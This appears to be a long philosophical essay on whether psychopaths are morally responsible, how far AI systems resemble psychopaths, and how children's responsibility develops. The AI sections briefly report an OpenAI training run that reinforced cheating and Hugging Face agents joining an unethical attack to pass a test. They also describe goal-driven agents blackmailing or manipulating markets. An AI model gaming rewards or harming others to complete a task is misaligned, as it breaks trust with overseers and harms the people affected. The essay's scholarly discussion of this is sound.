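In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the motive to condemn everything in order to look virtuous. They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, and healthy people outside prison, after telling them that half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules. Offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. More intelligent offenders did better, and, as Levy notes, those with higher scores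 for the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

Levy thinks the new instructions changed the question. Blair asked the men what they themselves thought was wrong, whereas the new instructions in effect had offenders say what most people would think. An anthropologist can correctly sort a society's taboos without believing in any of them. Telling offenders that exactly half the acts belonged in each category also made it easier for a clever one to work out the answers. The link with the emotional traits fits this objection, since a man who runs out of clues has to fall back on his own judgment. But that link is a modest finding compared with the lack of any overall effect of psychopathy.

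*Beyond Trolleyology* reports a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathic traits differ from other people both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. However, the participants with such traits were online workers, not diagnosed psychopaths.

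In 2020 Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues reviewed about 25 years of research and concluded that clinically diagnosed psychopaths seemed as capable of moral judgment as other people. Sackris writes that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. Levy calls the support for it "partial", because Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam found in 2010 that young people with psychopathic traits could tell moral from conventional offences but did not reliably use a teacher's permission to do so. Psychopaths may still have a narrower deficit that standard tests miss. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* tested members of the public, separating judgments about physical harm from judgments about emotional distress, and found an effect of psychopathy. It suggests that standard dilemmas miss this because people can answer them from abstract principles,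 without any feeling for the victim.

The evidence that psychopaths feel differently is more direct. In 1997 Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 imprisoned killers diagnosed with psychopathy and measured changes in how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of emotional arousal. The men reacted less than other men to crying faces, but about the same to a shark's open jaws or a rolling pin. The sample was again small, and brain scans have not clearly explained the difference. Reviewers of the scanning studies have disagreed, for example, about whether psychopaths show unusually low activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. The evidence that psychopaths are less moved by other people's distress is currently stronger than the evidence that they cannot tell right from wrong.

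### The case for exempting psychopaths

Suppose that Colin, a psychopath of the controlled and uncaring kind, charms an elderly neighbour into lending him her savings and spends them on a cruise. He knows that she will lose her home. He does not see this as a reason to leave the money alone, and nobody could get him to see it as one.

Baxter argues that Colin is not responsible for ignoring his neighbour's interests, because nobody is responsible for failing to act on a reason they cannot recognise as a reason, and psychopaths cannot recognise reasons that come from other people's interests. Baxter compares them with a man in a paranoid delusion who attacks a stranger because he takes him for a hostile alien. The stranger was harmless, which was a good reason not to attack him, but the deluded man could not respond to it. Colin has no false beliefs about his neighbour, and Baxter accepts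 that a lack of concern does not excuse anyone by itself. An ordinary selfish man neglects his neighbour's interests too, but other people might persuade him that he was wrong. Baxter thinks that Colin cannot see other people as valuable at all, because he lacks the empathy through which people normally learn to do so.

Baxter's argument does not rely on Blair's experiments, which he considers too weak. Later findings pose more of a problem for other arguments. Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett argued in 2004 that psychopaths know what society and the law prohibit but seem unable to judge an act to be morally wrong. Meyer objects that psychopaths may make normal moral judgments but not be moved by them, as Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Jana Schaich Borg have suggested. If so, Fine and Kennett would lose their reason for exempting psychopaths. Baxter could keep his, because someone may know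 that an act is called wrong, and even agree, without seeing the victim's interests as a reason to do anything.

Concern about fairness supports the same conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think it unfair to expose a person to the harm of blame when nobody could reasonably expect him to recognise that he was doing wrong. Watson argued in 1987 that blame is an incipient form of communication, so it is pointless to blame someone who cannot understand the message. Stephen Morse similarly argues that blaming psychopaths is morally pointless, although it may have useful effects, because other people's rights and interests "have no purchase on their practical reasoning".

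Levy has defended exemption in two ways. His earlier argument used Blair's findings. If Colin sees every rule as a convention, he cannot be to blame for a moral wrong, and Levy thought that he could not even be fully to blame for breaking conventions. Jumping a queue, for example, is usually wrong because other people have planned around the rule, and only someone who appreciates their claims can see this. So Colin would deserve only the kind of blame that people deserve for breaking a trivial convention, such as a rule of fashion.

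In 2014 Levy argued that psychopaths deserve much less than full blame even if they understand what morality requires. What an act expresses depends on what the agent intends, and nobody can intend to harm a person as a person without understanding what personhood is and why it is valuable. Levy believes that psychopaths lack this understanding because they are bad at "mental time travel", which means remembering their own past and imagining their own future. Colin means to harm the neighbour, but on this account his act expresses no more than an ordinary person expresses by harming an animal.

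This would not excuse him completely, since people can deserve serious blame for cruelty to animals. Levy's argument also seems to fit some psychopaths better than others. To get the money, Colin had to know what his neighbour hoped for and feared, and which promises she would believe. He exploited her plans for her old age, so he has at least some idea of what it is to have a future. Levy could reply that Colin can use these facts without grasping why they matter, but then his argument rests mainly on Colin's failure to value persons, which makes it very similar to Baxter's.

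### The case for blaming them

Matthew Talbert agrees that psychopaths are morally blind but thinks they can still be blameworthy. A psychopath often knows what his reasons are and can tell others. When Colin chose the cruise, he may have considered the price, the weather and his chances of getting away with it, but he gave no weight to his neighbour's home. Talbert thinks this amounts to holding that she has no moral claim on him, and that blame is a fitting response to this objectionable stance even if he could never have taken a better one. Scanlon's theory has the same result. As Levy summarises it, we may blame psychopaths because of, not despite, the lack of moral concern their actions express.

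Talbert and others who hold such views also answer the charge of unfairness by suggesting that to blame someone is to protest against how he has treated people. Colin's neighbour can protest, to him and to anyone else who will listen, that she counts for something, whether or not he is able to agree. On this view her protest need not be a penalty, so it can be fair even if he had no fair chance to avoid it.

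Meyer objects that Talbert credits psychopaths with a judgment that they don't make. From her reading of Cleckley and Hare, she thinks they never consider other people's moral worth, and so never judge that others lack it. Angela Smith would reply that people can show what they think is important without deciding anything, as when someone forgets a close friend's birthday. But forgetting the birthday shows something because you normally care about your friend's feelings, or at least could. A colour-blind driver who ignores the colour of a traffic light doesn't show that he thinks the colour is unimportant, and the same may be true of psychopaths who ignore other people's moral worth, if they are unable to recognise it.

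Yet Colin also differs from the driver, who cannot see the colour. Colin knows that his neighbour will be homeless, but he cannot see that this is a reason not to take her money. Levy and Shoemaker would say that he fails to respect her but does not show her disrespect, because disrespect requires understanding the standards one violates. Talbert would say that he does show her disrespect, because he knows that she will lose her home and gives this no weight.

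Heidi Maibom defends the responsibility of psychopaths on different grounds. She argues that they are not wholly without empathy, and that nobody has shown them to lack the many other abilities that deepen people's understanding of morality. For instance, a man might refrain from violence because he saw that giving in to every impulse would make him less free. Levy cites studies of moral values that give Maibom's view some support, in which people high in psychopathy gave less weight than others to harm and fairness, but about as much to authority, loyalty and purity.

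Meyer replies that such ideals would hold back few psychopaths, because they are impulsive and their commitments don't last. This reply does not work for Colin, who is not impulsive. But his respect for loyalty would help only if he saw his fraud as disloyal, and it would not show him that his neighbour's ruin mattered for her sake. Maibom's point that empathy varies is more promising. A psychopath can score 30 and still have some empathy, which would make him at least partly responsible on Baxter's own principle.

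### Shoemaker's divided verdict

In 2011 Shoemaker gave a separate answer for each of his three senses of responsibility. He held that a psychopath's conduct is attributable to the psychopath because it reflects his commitments, however shallow. The psychopath is also answerable, to the extent that those commitments rest on reasons others can ask him to defend. But he is not accountable, because a demand to be sensitive to other people's interests "is simply lost" on him. By 2015 Shoemaker still held that psychopaths are not accountable, but he had become less sure about his answers on attributability and answerability.

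Shoemaker's later account of accountability explains how a psychopath can read people so well and still lack regard for them. Shoemaker distinguishes detached empathy from identifying empathy. A person with detached empathy observes what someone else feels while keeping his own concerns entirely apart. A person with identifying empathy takes up her point of view as partly his own. Colin needs detached empathy to swindle his neighbour, and may be better at it than most people. Without identifying empathy, he cannot give her the regard that an angry person demands, so anger at him would not be fitting. Shoemaker allows that a psychopath's capacity for identifying empathy may be only impaired, in which case he is less accountable rather than not accountable at all.

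In 2011 Shoemaker held without qualification that psychopaths are answerable for what they do, but his view is more limited in the passages from *Responsibility From the Margins* that Meyer quotes. He writes there that psychopaths can undoubtedly weigh reasons for and against an act in many matters that do not involve regard for others. But if someone's wish to avoid pain does not even seem to them a reason not to hurt her, they are impaired in recognising the very reason she wants them to answer for.

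So Colin can be answerable for taking a cruise instead of paying off his debts, and if he regrets it, his regret is fitting. He is much less answerable, if at all, for taking his neighbour's savings instead of letting her keep them. The same is true of most decisions people would want to hold him to account for. It isn't true of every decision with a moral side, because he may see some reasons against a wrong act, such as the risk of prison. He could then defend his judgment about that risk, but not his judgment about his neighbour.

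Meyer finds this too simple, because people ask "Why?" in several senses. Colin may be able to say what motivated him. If he is observant, he may also be able to say what other people would object to, at least until the conversation gets complicated. She therefore considers psychopaths somewhat answerable even in moral matters. Her evidence includes a 1951 study in which girls high in psychopathic traits gave unusual answers to moral problems when they had to complete them in their own words, but not when they could choose from a list. Shoemaker would probably not accept her conclusion, since someone can report other people's reasons without being able to weigh them. The girls' results seem to support him, because they suggest that such people may recognise accepted values without being able to use them as guides.

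Shoemaker had the most trouble with attributability. Paul Litton had argued that psychopaths have a weakened capacity for evaluative standards of any kind. Following him, Shoemaker suggested in 2015 that they hardly see anything as worthwhile, including their own long-term good. But if they have no cares or commitments, they have no character in his sense, and disdain for them is as mistaken as anger. Shoemaker saw this problem but still concluded that there was "a quite plausible story" on which psychopaths are fully responsible in the attributability sense, because they are cruel, manipulative and so on.

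Meyer offers such a story, in which a psychopath's particular aims come and go but his callousness remains, and his acts reflect it. However, callousness is mainly an absence of care, and Shoemaker's theory requires cares or commitments. Cruelty, in the sense of enjoying other people's suffering, fits the theory better. Colin does not enjoy his neighbour's suffering, but he may have a lasting love of comfort and admiration, untempered by concern for others. That would count as a character in Shoemaker's sense, and would make him a fitting target of disdain for being greedy and ruthless. A psychopath whose interests all faded within days would be a much more doubtful case.

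### What evidence could change the verdict?

The argument for exempting psychopaths needs both a moral principle, that people are not to blame for ignoring reasons they cannot recognise, and a psychological claim, that psychopaths cannot recognise the relevant reasons. Experiments can test only the psychological claim. Levy predicts that psychopaths will deny that some moral rules bind them if they are asked in the right way and have nothing to gain by pretending. If they sincerely affirmed the rules instead, this would count against his view that they lack moral knowledge. It would not change Shoemaker's verdict on accountability, because regard depends on empathy, not on correct beliefs. Shoemaker would have to reconsider, however, if psychopaths could take up another person's point of view when given an incentive. Colin would then be more like an ordinary selfish man, who neglects his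 neighbour but could do better.

Sackris doubts that anyone could have the selective incapacity that the case for exempting psychopaths seems to require. The brain appears to have no separate system for moral judgment. Feelings also help people choose their food and clothes, so someone whose feelings were too dull for moral judgment should have trouble with these choices too. This is a good objection to the idea of a single broken moral faculty. It does less damage to Baxter's view, which requires only that psychopaths respond too weakly to other people to see them as valuable. Blair's results with pictures of crying faces offer some evidence of that. Shoemaker and Litton already believe that the impairment goes beyond morality. David Lykken found, for example, that psychopaths waiting for an electric shock showed little of the anxiety that other people did.

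A general impairment would also weaken Talbert's argument, which relies on the principle that blame can fit anyone whose conduct expresses an objectionable judgment, and on the psychological claim that psychopaths make judgments about reasons. The neuroscientist Kent Kiehl reports that when he asked one killer why he had murdered his victims, the man's mind "just went blank". If he acted on no reasons, his crimes may express no view of his victims, and Talbert would have less to blame him for. The same evidence would therefore weaken the case for blaming both kinds of psychopath on Shoemaker's view, but only the impulsive kind on Talbert's, because a planner like Colin plainly weighs reasons. Baxter and Talbert could agree on every fact about Colin's mind and still disagree about whether he deserves his neighbour's anger.

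## How far are AI systems like psychopaths?

A psychopath can understand his neighbour well enough to swindle her and still feel nothing for her. Many people suspect that an AI system would treat them the same way, and journalists have played on this suspicion with headlines such as "All AIs are psychopaths". The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh made the comparison earlier, in 2010. He argued that if morality depends on emotions, nobody can yet build a moral robot, because robots have no consciousness, mental states or feelings, and that engineers could at most program a robot to follow moral rules. He called such a robot "psychopathic" and thought it would be dangerous.

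Rules have gaps, which is one reason to expect danger. Suppose a care robot has orders to keep a frail patient in bed, and the building catches fire. If nobody wrote a rule about fires, the robot will keep him in bed. A nurse would get him out without a rule, because she would be afraid for him.

Coeckelbergh thought that engineers might do better with robots that learned to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He found this less objectionable than it may sound, because people also rely on appearances with one another. People can't directly check that a friend's sympathy is real, but her sympathetic manner is usually good evidence of it, and those who discover that it was an act stop feeling grateful. Colin's neighbour trusted him because he appeared to care. A robot that only appeared to care would in that respect be more like Colin than a robot that merely followed rules would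 be.

### Amoral calculators

In 2025 Nerantzi argued that AI systems and psychopaths both lack moral emotions, such as guilt, remorse and compassion, but have intact instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. She calls them "amoral calculators".

Her claim covers only "subclinical" psychopaths like Colin, who are callous and manipulative but not impulsive or violent. Many lead fairly normal lives and do well in business. It also covers only AI systems that engineers build on what Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading textbook calls the rational-agent approach. Such a system takes whichever action it expects will best achieve its assigned goal. It will blackmail its opponent if that is the surest way to win at chess, or manipulate the market if its goal is profit.

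Both psychopaths and AI systems can also imitate emotions they don't feel. Customer-service software can detect anger in a caller's words and reply soothingly, though it has never felt anger. Nerantzi compares this with the psychopath Jack Abbott, who wrote from prison that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination".

She accepts that psychopaths and AI systems lack moral emotions for different reasons. A psychopath is a conscious human being whose capacity for guilt and compassion is impaired, while an AI system, as far as anyone can show, feels nothing. She still thinks the comparison is useful, because it raises the question of whether an agent without moral emotions can be responsible, regardless of why it lacks them.

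### The argument from consistency

Most writers on the subject think that AI systems are neither morally nor criminally responsible for the harm they do. Courts, however, generally convict psychopaths. The insanity defence protects people who are out of touch with reality, but not people who know what they are doing and don't care. Nerantzi argues that the view about AI systems and the treatment of psychopaths each give us reason to question the other.

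If AI systems are exempt because they lack moral emotions, the same lack should count in favour of exempting psychopaths. The law would then have to widen the insanity defence to cover emotional impairments as well as cognitive ones. If courts are right to convict psychopaths, however, a lack of moral emotions is not enough to exempt an AI system.

Nerantzi's argument applies only to those who give real weight to AI systems' lack of emotions when exempting them from responsibility. Suppose that a swimming pool refuses to hire a ten-year-old lifeguard who knows no first aid. If it refused him because he knows no first aid, it should also refuse adults who know none. If it refused him because he is ten, nothing follows about adults. Writers on AI usually have several reasons for exempting AI systems, such as that the systems are not conscious, cannot suffer and do not choose their own goals.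 Someone who relies on those reasons can consistently go on convicting psychopaths.

She tries to extend the argument to those who exempt AI systems from responsibility because AI systems cannot suffer and so punishment would mean nothing to them. She cites a 2016 study that linked psychopathic traits to a higher pain tolerance. But people who tolerate more pain than most can still suffer and dread prison. At most, the study suggests that some punishments are milder for them.

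A pool that employs adults who know no first aid cannot refuse to hire a ten-year-old boy on that ground alone, but it can still refuse him because he is ten. Similarly, the conviction of psychopaths removes one obstacle to holding AI systems criminally responsible but leaves all the others in place, as Nerantzi says. AI systems differ from psychopaths in many ways, any of which might justify treating them differently.

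The step also concerns only criminal law, and people disagree about what criminal law is for. If a conviction should state the truth about someone's blameworthiness, then convicting a psychopath implies that he is blameworthy. If the purpose is to keep people safe and willing to cooperate, a court might have good reason to convict him even if it would be a mistake to resent him. Convicting psychopaths would then be no evidence about whether it could be fitting to resent an AI system.

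### Could criminal law address an AI system?

Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, use the conviction of psychopaths in this way. A crime normally requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. They imagine a medical robot that gives a patient a fatal drug. If the robot did not know that the patient was allergic to the drug, the death was an accident. If it knew, and gave him the drug to save the cost of his treatment, its act would be homicide if a human had done it.

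They think a robot could know and intend in the sense that matters to the law. On their account, it believes that the patient is allergic if it has an internal state that is caused by his allergy and helps guide its behaviour accordingly. Intention is harder to prove, but courts already presume that people intend the foreseeable results of what they knowingly do, and could presume the same of a machine.

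Criminal responsibility also requires the ability to respond to reasons. Lawyers use the term "partial psychopath" for an agent that understands its conduct and the penalties for it but has no moral motivation to obey the law. Courts generally hold partial psychopaths responsible, so Lagioia and Sartor conclude that an AI system does not need moral motivation to be responsible either. Some legal scholars object that punishing a psychopath for a wrong he cannot understand violates his fundamental rights. Lagioia and Sartor reply that this objection does not apply to AI systems unless they have fundamental rights too.

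This reply shows only that punishing the system would not be unfair to it. The same is true of a car, which has done nothing to deserve punishment. Lagioia and Sartor do not claim that any AI system deserves punishment. They hold that the capacity to respond to reasons is necessary but not sufficient for criminal responsibility, and that lawmakers should decide the matter on practical grounds, chiefly whether punishing AI systems would deter them.

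Deterrence works on Colin because he would be the one in prison. An AI agent will consider a fine only if its design or training makes it treat fines as a cost. If the money comes from its user's account, the user has more reason to worry than the agent does. Anyone who can make an agent averse to fines could also try to make it averse to crime. Lagioia and Sartor describe such systems, which represent legal rules and weigh them against other considerations. For example, a self-driving car might have a rule against crossing a solid line but cross it to avoid hitting pedestrians.

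In practice, the authorities have pursued people rather than AI systems. In 2014, two Swiss-based artists gave a shopping program $100 in Bitcoin a week to spend at random in an illegal online market. Its purchases included ten ecstasy pills. Prosecutors seized the program and threatened the artists with prosecution, then dropped the case because of the public interest in the questions the work raised. A program that buys at random does not intend to buy drugs, so it would have escaped conviction whether or not it had moral emotions. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, written while an EU directive on civil liability for AI was still a draft, found no major initiative to adapt criminal liability to AI at the EU level or in most countries.

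### Where the likeness fails

Maibom argues that some psychopaths are not wholly without empathy, which may make them partly responsible. An AI system with no feelings lacks even this limited empathy, so the same reason for partial responsibility does not apply to it, even though the two may seem alike when they do harm. This leaves open whether an agent without feelings could be accountable on some other basis.

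Nerantzi describes both kinds of agent as "rational calculators of their own interest". This is true of Colin, who wanted a cruise. But the kind of AI agent she describes pursues a goal that somebody else gave it, and gains nothing by achieving it. If it defrauded the neighbour on its user's instructions, the greed would be the user's. The agent would be more like an employee who does whatever his boss tells him. People judge such an employee differently from a swindler, calling him servile or weak and asking whether he could have refused.

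The textbook design is also a poor description of a language model. A language model first learns to predict text written by people who praise, accuse, apologise and forgive. Its developers then train it to refuse harmful requests and to express concern for people. It has no single fixed goal that everything else serves. But training can push a language model toward the textbook design if the rewards depend mostly on whether it completes tasks and little on how. The OpenAI training run that reinforced cheating may have had this effect. So some language models may be much more like Nerantzi's calculator than others, depending on how their developers trained them.

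The Hugging Face agents joined an attack that they recognised as unethical, as a psychopath might, but ordinary people also do things they know to be wrong. A man who lies about his expenses isn't a psychopath if he is ashamed of it and would never cheat his friends. Colin is different because other people's interests never count with him, even when he would lose nothing by respecting them. A single break-in by agents under pressure to pass a test cannot show that they are this indifferent to others.

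### Do language models tell moral wrongs from broken conventions?

In the moral/conventional test, subjects judge whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. The test would be natural to try on language models, but researchers disagree about what it shows even in humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* discusses whether it fails in other cultures and with less typical offences.

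An early study compared how well people and a language model explained why an act was or was not wrong. The British Psychological Society reports that 286 participants read ten pairs of passages, one by a person and one by AI in each pair. Some acts were moral wrongs, such as holding someone at gunpoint, and others were breaches of convention, such as a man wearing a skirt to the office. Participants tended to rate the AI passages as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. According to *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), this advantage was larger for the moral wrongs. The ratings are evidence that the model could write persuasively about both sorts of act, but they don't show whether it saw a difference in kind between them.

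*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It compared how severely models and people rate short descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models judged harm and unfairness more severely than people did, and disloyalty and disobedience less severely. Apart from those made by xAI and Meta, the models gave breaches of social norms an average score of about zero, whereas the psychopaths Blair tested tended to take such breaches too seriously. But Blair also measured whether people thought an act would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it. Someone may think this about stealing a pencil and still think the theft trivial.

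In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined the internals of 14 fairly small, freely available models. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed by a word or two, such as one about comforting a crying child and another about mocking him. Some pairs concerned morality, others concerned prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence, and a third group described good or bad situations without judging anyone's conduct. Five people who did not know the study's purpose checked the pairs, and 227 were kept.

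The researchers then copied the output of one small part of the network, an "attention head", from when the model processed one phrase of a pair to when it processed the other. If the model's verdict changed, that head had helped to produce it. In each model, the ten heads that mattered most for moral verdicts mattered about as much for verdicts about rudeness or recklessness. Their share of the total effect was the same for both kinds of verdict when the prompt contained the word "morally" (a ratio of 1.00) and nearly the same without it (0.90). On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral test cases, removing these heads reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 percent. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 percent.

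If Sackris is right about the brain, normal people may use the same machinery to judge theft and bad manners, so a model that does this is not necessarily like the psychopath Blair's theory describes. The models could also tell the standards apart. When Liga and colleagues had them complete a sentence about what an act was "a matter of", the models ranked the annotators' answer highest 81 to 92 percent of the time. They often gave more weight to harming someone else than to suffering the same harm oneself.

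Removing the models' information about the standard made little difference to their moral verdicts. The researchers tried this in eight models, and in seven of them the verdicts weakened by 2 to 11 percent. The models may be like the anthropologist sorting other people's taboos. But nobody has made the same measurement on a human brain, so we cannot say whether a normal person's verdicts depend on the distinction any more than the models' do.

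### Moral considerations or surface wording?

Someone who understands a moral question should change her answer when the morally relevant facts change, and otherwise keep it. Language models have failed at both. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' choices in dilemmas could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

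*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that four models agreed well with people on 30 familiar scenarios. Researchers then changed the wording so that the scenarios looked much the same but meant something different. People think much less of a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners than of one to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, but the models judged the two campaigns to be morally similar. They also disapproved of setting traps for both rats and cats. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well distinguish "rightfully" from "wrongfully". The result still shows how a model can score well on well-known scenarios, which may be in its training data, without following what makes them right or wrong.

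Not every effect of wording is superficial. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. An earlier study had found that OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended diverting it less often than another of the company's models, which might suggest a moral objection to sacrificing one person for five. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI’s Models Really?*, asked "Is it morally permissible…?" instead of "Should I…?", and 99 percent of GPT-4o's answers favoured the sacrifice. He attributes the earlier result to GPT-4o refusing, for safety reasons, to advise someone who seemed to be asking for permission to kill, as a cautious person might also do.

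There is some evidence that more recent models respond to morally relevant details. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports tests of 22 models on scenarios where someone could break a moral rule. Without added context, 19 of them leaned toward keeping the rule. When the researchers added details about consequences, emotions or personal relationships, most models became more willing to break it. Such details also sway people. To be sure that the models were responding to the meaning of the details, researchers would also need to add morally irrelevant details of the same length and find that the answers didn't change.

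Agreement with people's moral judgments is a poor substitute for such tests. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that ratings by two OpenAI models correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. Even perfect agreement would not prove understanding. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes.

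### Do they know the words but not the meaning?

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat and Singh (2026) come close to saying that language models, like Cleckley's patient, know the words of morality but not their meaning. They had models classify more than 600 answers that 13 language models gave to six moral dilemmas, using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Most adults reason at the fourth stage, where law and social order come first. The models' answers nearly always belonged to the top two stages, which concern rights and universal principles, regardless of the model's size. Kasat and Singh call this pattern "moral ventriloquism".

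But a language model learns from adult writing, so we shouldn't expect it to pass through the stages of childhood, whether or not it understands anything. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, gives a stronger reason to doubt that they understand moral principles. It reports that high scores on a test based on Kohlberg's theory of moral development fall substantially when researchers change the language or the prompt. A person who understood a principle in English would still understand it in another language she spoke well.

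Psychopaths are often worse at using moral words than language models are. Novelli's *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* repeats some of Hare's examples. One inmate said he worried about his hardworking mother and wanted to make her life easier, but also that he looked forward to spending the money he had stolen from her on a party. Another thought that the man he murdered had benefited by learning "a hard lesson about life". Novelli suggested that people need the feelings behind these words to use them properly, so a machine that used them well would give us evidence that it had feelings. He gave an early Google chatbot as an example of a machine that failed, because it answered "what is immoral?" with "the fact that you have a child".

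Language models now pass that test easily, but perhaps not because they have feelings. They learned which words go with which situations from an enormous amount of writing by people who did have the feelings. A model's ability to write well about remorse is therefore much weaker evidence of feeling than Novelli supposed. Models' conduct also sometimes doesn't match their words. Harvard's Ash Center describes a study in which four leading models said that they felt conflicted about hard ethical choices and then chose decisively. That is a little like the inmate who said he felt remorse for a murder but did not "feel bad inside about it". The mismatch is not conclusive, since people who are truly torn must also choose in the end.

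Whether the saying fits depends on what it takes to know the meaning of a word like "cruel". If it takes the ability to recognise cruel acts and say what would make them worse, language models know much of the meaning, though rewording a case can change their answers. Colin is more consistent, and would not change his mind about what will happen to his neighbour because someone relabelled the options. If knowing the meaning also takes being moved by cruelty, Colin does not know it, and asking a language model cannot establish whether it does.

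An AI agent's conduct would be better evidence. Researchers could ask the agent whether a harmful act would still be wrong if its instructions allowed it, then give it a task on which it would score better by committing that act. They would need to vary the wording and hide that it was a test. An agent that consistently said the act was wrong and did it anyway would be much like Colin. An agent that refused and accepted the lower score would not fit the description "amoral calculator", though we still would not know what it felt.

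## What responsibility do children have, and could an AI system have it too?

Colin, the psychopath who swindled his neighbour, will probably be no more responsible at sixty than he was at thirty, but a six-year-old will be far more responsible at sixteen, and her parents keep this in mind when they correct her. Strawson thought that parents cannot simply manage a young child, even though she is exempt, because children are "potentially and increasingly capable" of feeling resentment and gratitude and of being fitting targets for them. A father may pretend to be hurt when his toddler bites him, so that she learns what biting does, and find a few years later that he is no longer pretending. Strawson thought that this change was too gradual to have a sharp beginning or end.

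### Childhood as a provisional condition

*Childhood and Personhood* (Schapiro, 2003) describes a six-year-old who draws on her father's desk with a marker pen. She should have known better and could have stopped herself, so she has no ordinary excuse. Her father makes her apologise and help clean the desk, much as he would expect his wife to if she had done it. But he is only disappointed in the girl, whereas he might have resented his wife. Schapiro thinks that people resent those they regard as equals, and that the father is acting as a supervisor, whose job is to make the girl fit to live by certain standards.

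Schapiro argues that adults have authority over children because children cannot yet make choices that are fully their own, whether good or bad. Many philosophers instead justify this authority by saying that children choose badly, but she replies that plenty of adults do too, and nobody may force a grown woman to wear warmer pyjamas. Following Kant, she holds that instinct governs other animals, while human beings can ask whether an impulse gives them a good reason to act, so they have to work out principles for themselves. Nell has started doing this but has not finished. Schapiro compares her with a friend who decides, during a severe depression, to leave a job she normally enjoys. We may feel that the friend is no longer herself, and Nell is "not yet herself". Adults should listen to Nell but may treat what she says as provisional. They may have the final say only if they use it to protect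 her and help her learn to govern herself.

Schapiro calls this the attributability argument, but she uses "attributable" more strictly than Shoemaker does. She thinks an act is attributable to someone who can claim it as representing her and take responsibility for it. Shoemaker requires only that the act express her cares or commitments. If Nell shares her sweets with her little brother every day because she adores him, Shoemaker's account lets us admire her for it while she is still a child.

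PLATO's *What is a child* questions whether people tell children from adults in the way Schapiro suggests, and some forty-year-olds do count as adults without having settled principles. Anca Gheaus (2015), in *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, places Schapiro in a tradition, going back to Aristotle, of seeing children as unfinished adults. If children were only that, a pill that made Nell an adult overnight would be good for her, but few parents would give it to her.

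### Are children responsible in their own right?

Nell's father could be right not to resent her even if she is already somewhat responsible. Michael Tiboris's *Blaming the Kids* (2014) draws on developmental psychology to argue that children are less responsible to the extent that they are less competent at using their moral abilities to meet social demands. On his view, their responsibility is not diminished by an inability to take part in moral conversation or to form a principled idea of themselves. This gives us a way to decide whether peer pressure, for example, should count in a child's favour. Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg (2005) found that having friends present increased risk-taking in a driving game more for teenagers than for adults. So a teenager who joins a burglary because her friends urged her to has a better excuse than an adult who does the same.

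Michael Burroughs (2020) argues in *Navigating the Penumbra* that philosophers have focused too much on what a child can do by herself. Adults are bad at judging how developed a particular child's abilities are, and those abilities depend partly on how the people around her treat her. Burroughs thinks that holding her responsible within a supportive relationship helps her use the agency she has and brings out more of it. He regards children as already participants in the moral community.

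If relationships matter in this way, whether a child is responsible may depend on who is holding her responsible. *Blaming Kids* (2022) argues that children may rightly blame one another, because the competence that responsibility requires is relative to the person blaming. A five-year-old can be properly angry with a friend who kicks over her tower, but the same anger would be ridiculous in a passing adult. Larisa Svirsky similarly holds that a child can be responsible to her parents before she is responsible to everyone else.

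### Which kind of responsibility comes first?

Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility require different abilities, which children acquire at different times. Babies become attached to particular people before their first birthday. These attachments are probably cares in Shoemaker's sense, since a baby is content when her mother is there and distressed when she leaves. Commitments must come later, because making one means taking a stand on what is worthwhile.

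Children show the beginnings of regard for others in their second year. In a 1997 experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, a woman tasted crackers and raw broccoli in front of toddlers and sometimes showed that she liked only the broccoli. When she then asked for some food, eighteen-month-olds tended to give her broccoli, although they preferred crackers themselves, while fourteen-month-olds gave her crackers. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2006 that eighteen-month-olds often handed an adult a marker he had dropped and was reaching for, but seldom one he had thrown down on purpose. Daphne Brandenburg (2021), in *Consequentialism and the Responsibility of Children*, mentions similar findings about sharing and comforting, and notes that psychologists strongly disagree about what explains such behaviour.

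By about four, most children understand that someone else can believe something false, an understanding they need to excuse an honest mistake. Melanie Killen and colleagues told children about a pupil who was tidying up and threw away a paper bag, not knowing it held a classmate's cupcake. Children who did not yet understand false beliefs were more likely to think the pupil had meant harm. Even children who understand the rules may not connect wrongdoing with guilt. In 1988, Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian asked children how a child who had stolen another's sweets would feel. Most four-year-olds knew that stealing was wrong but thought the thief would be happy because he had the sweets. Most eight-year-olds thought he would feel bad.

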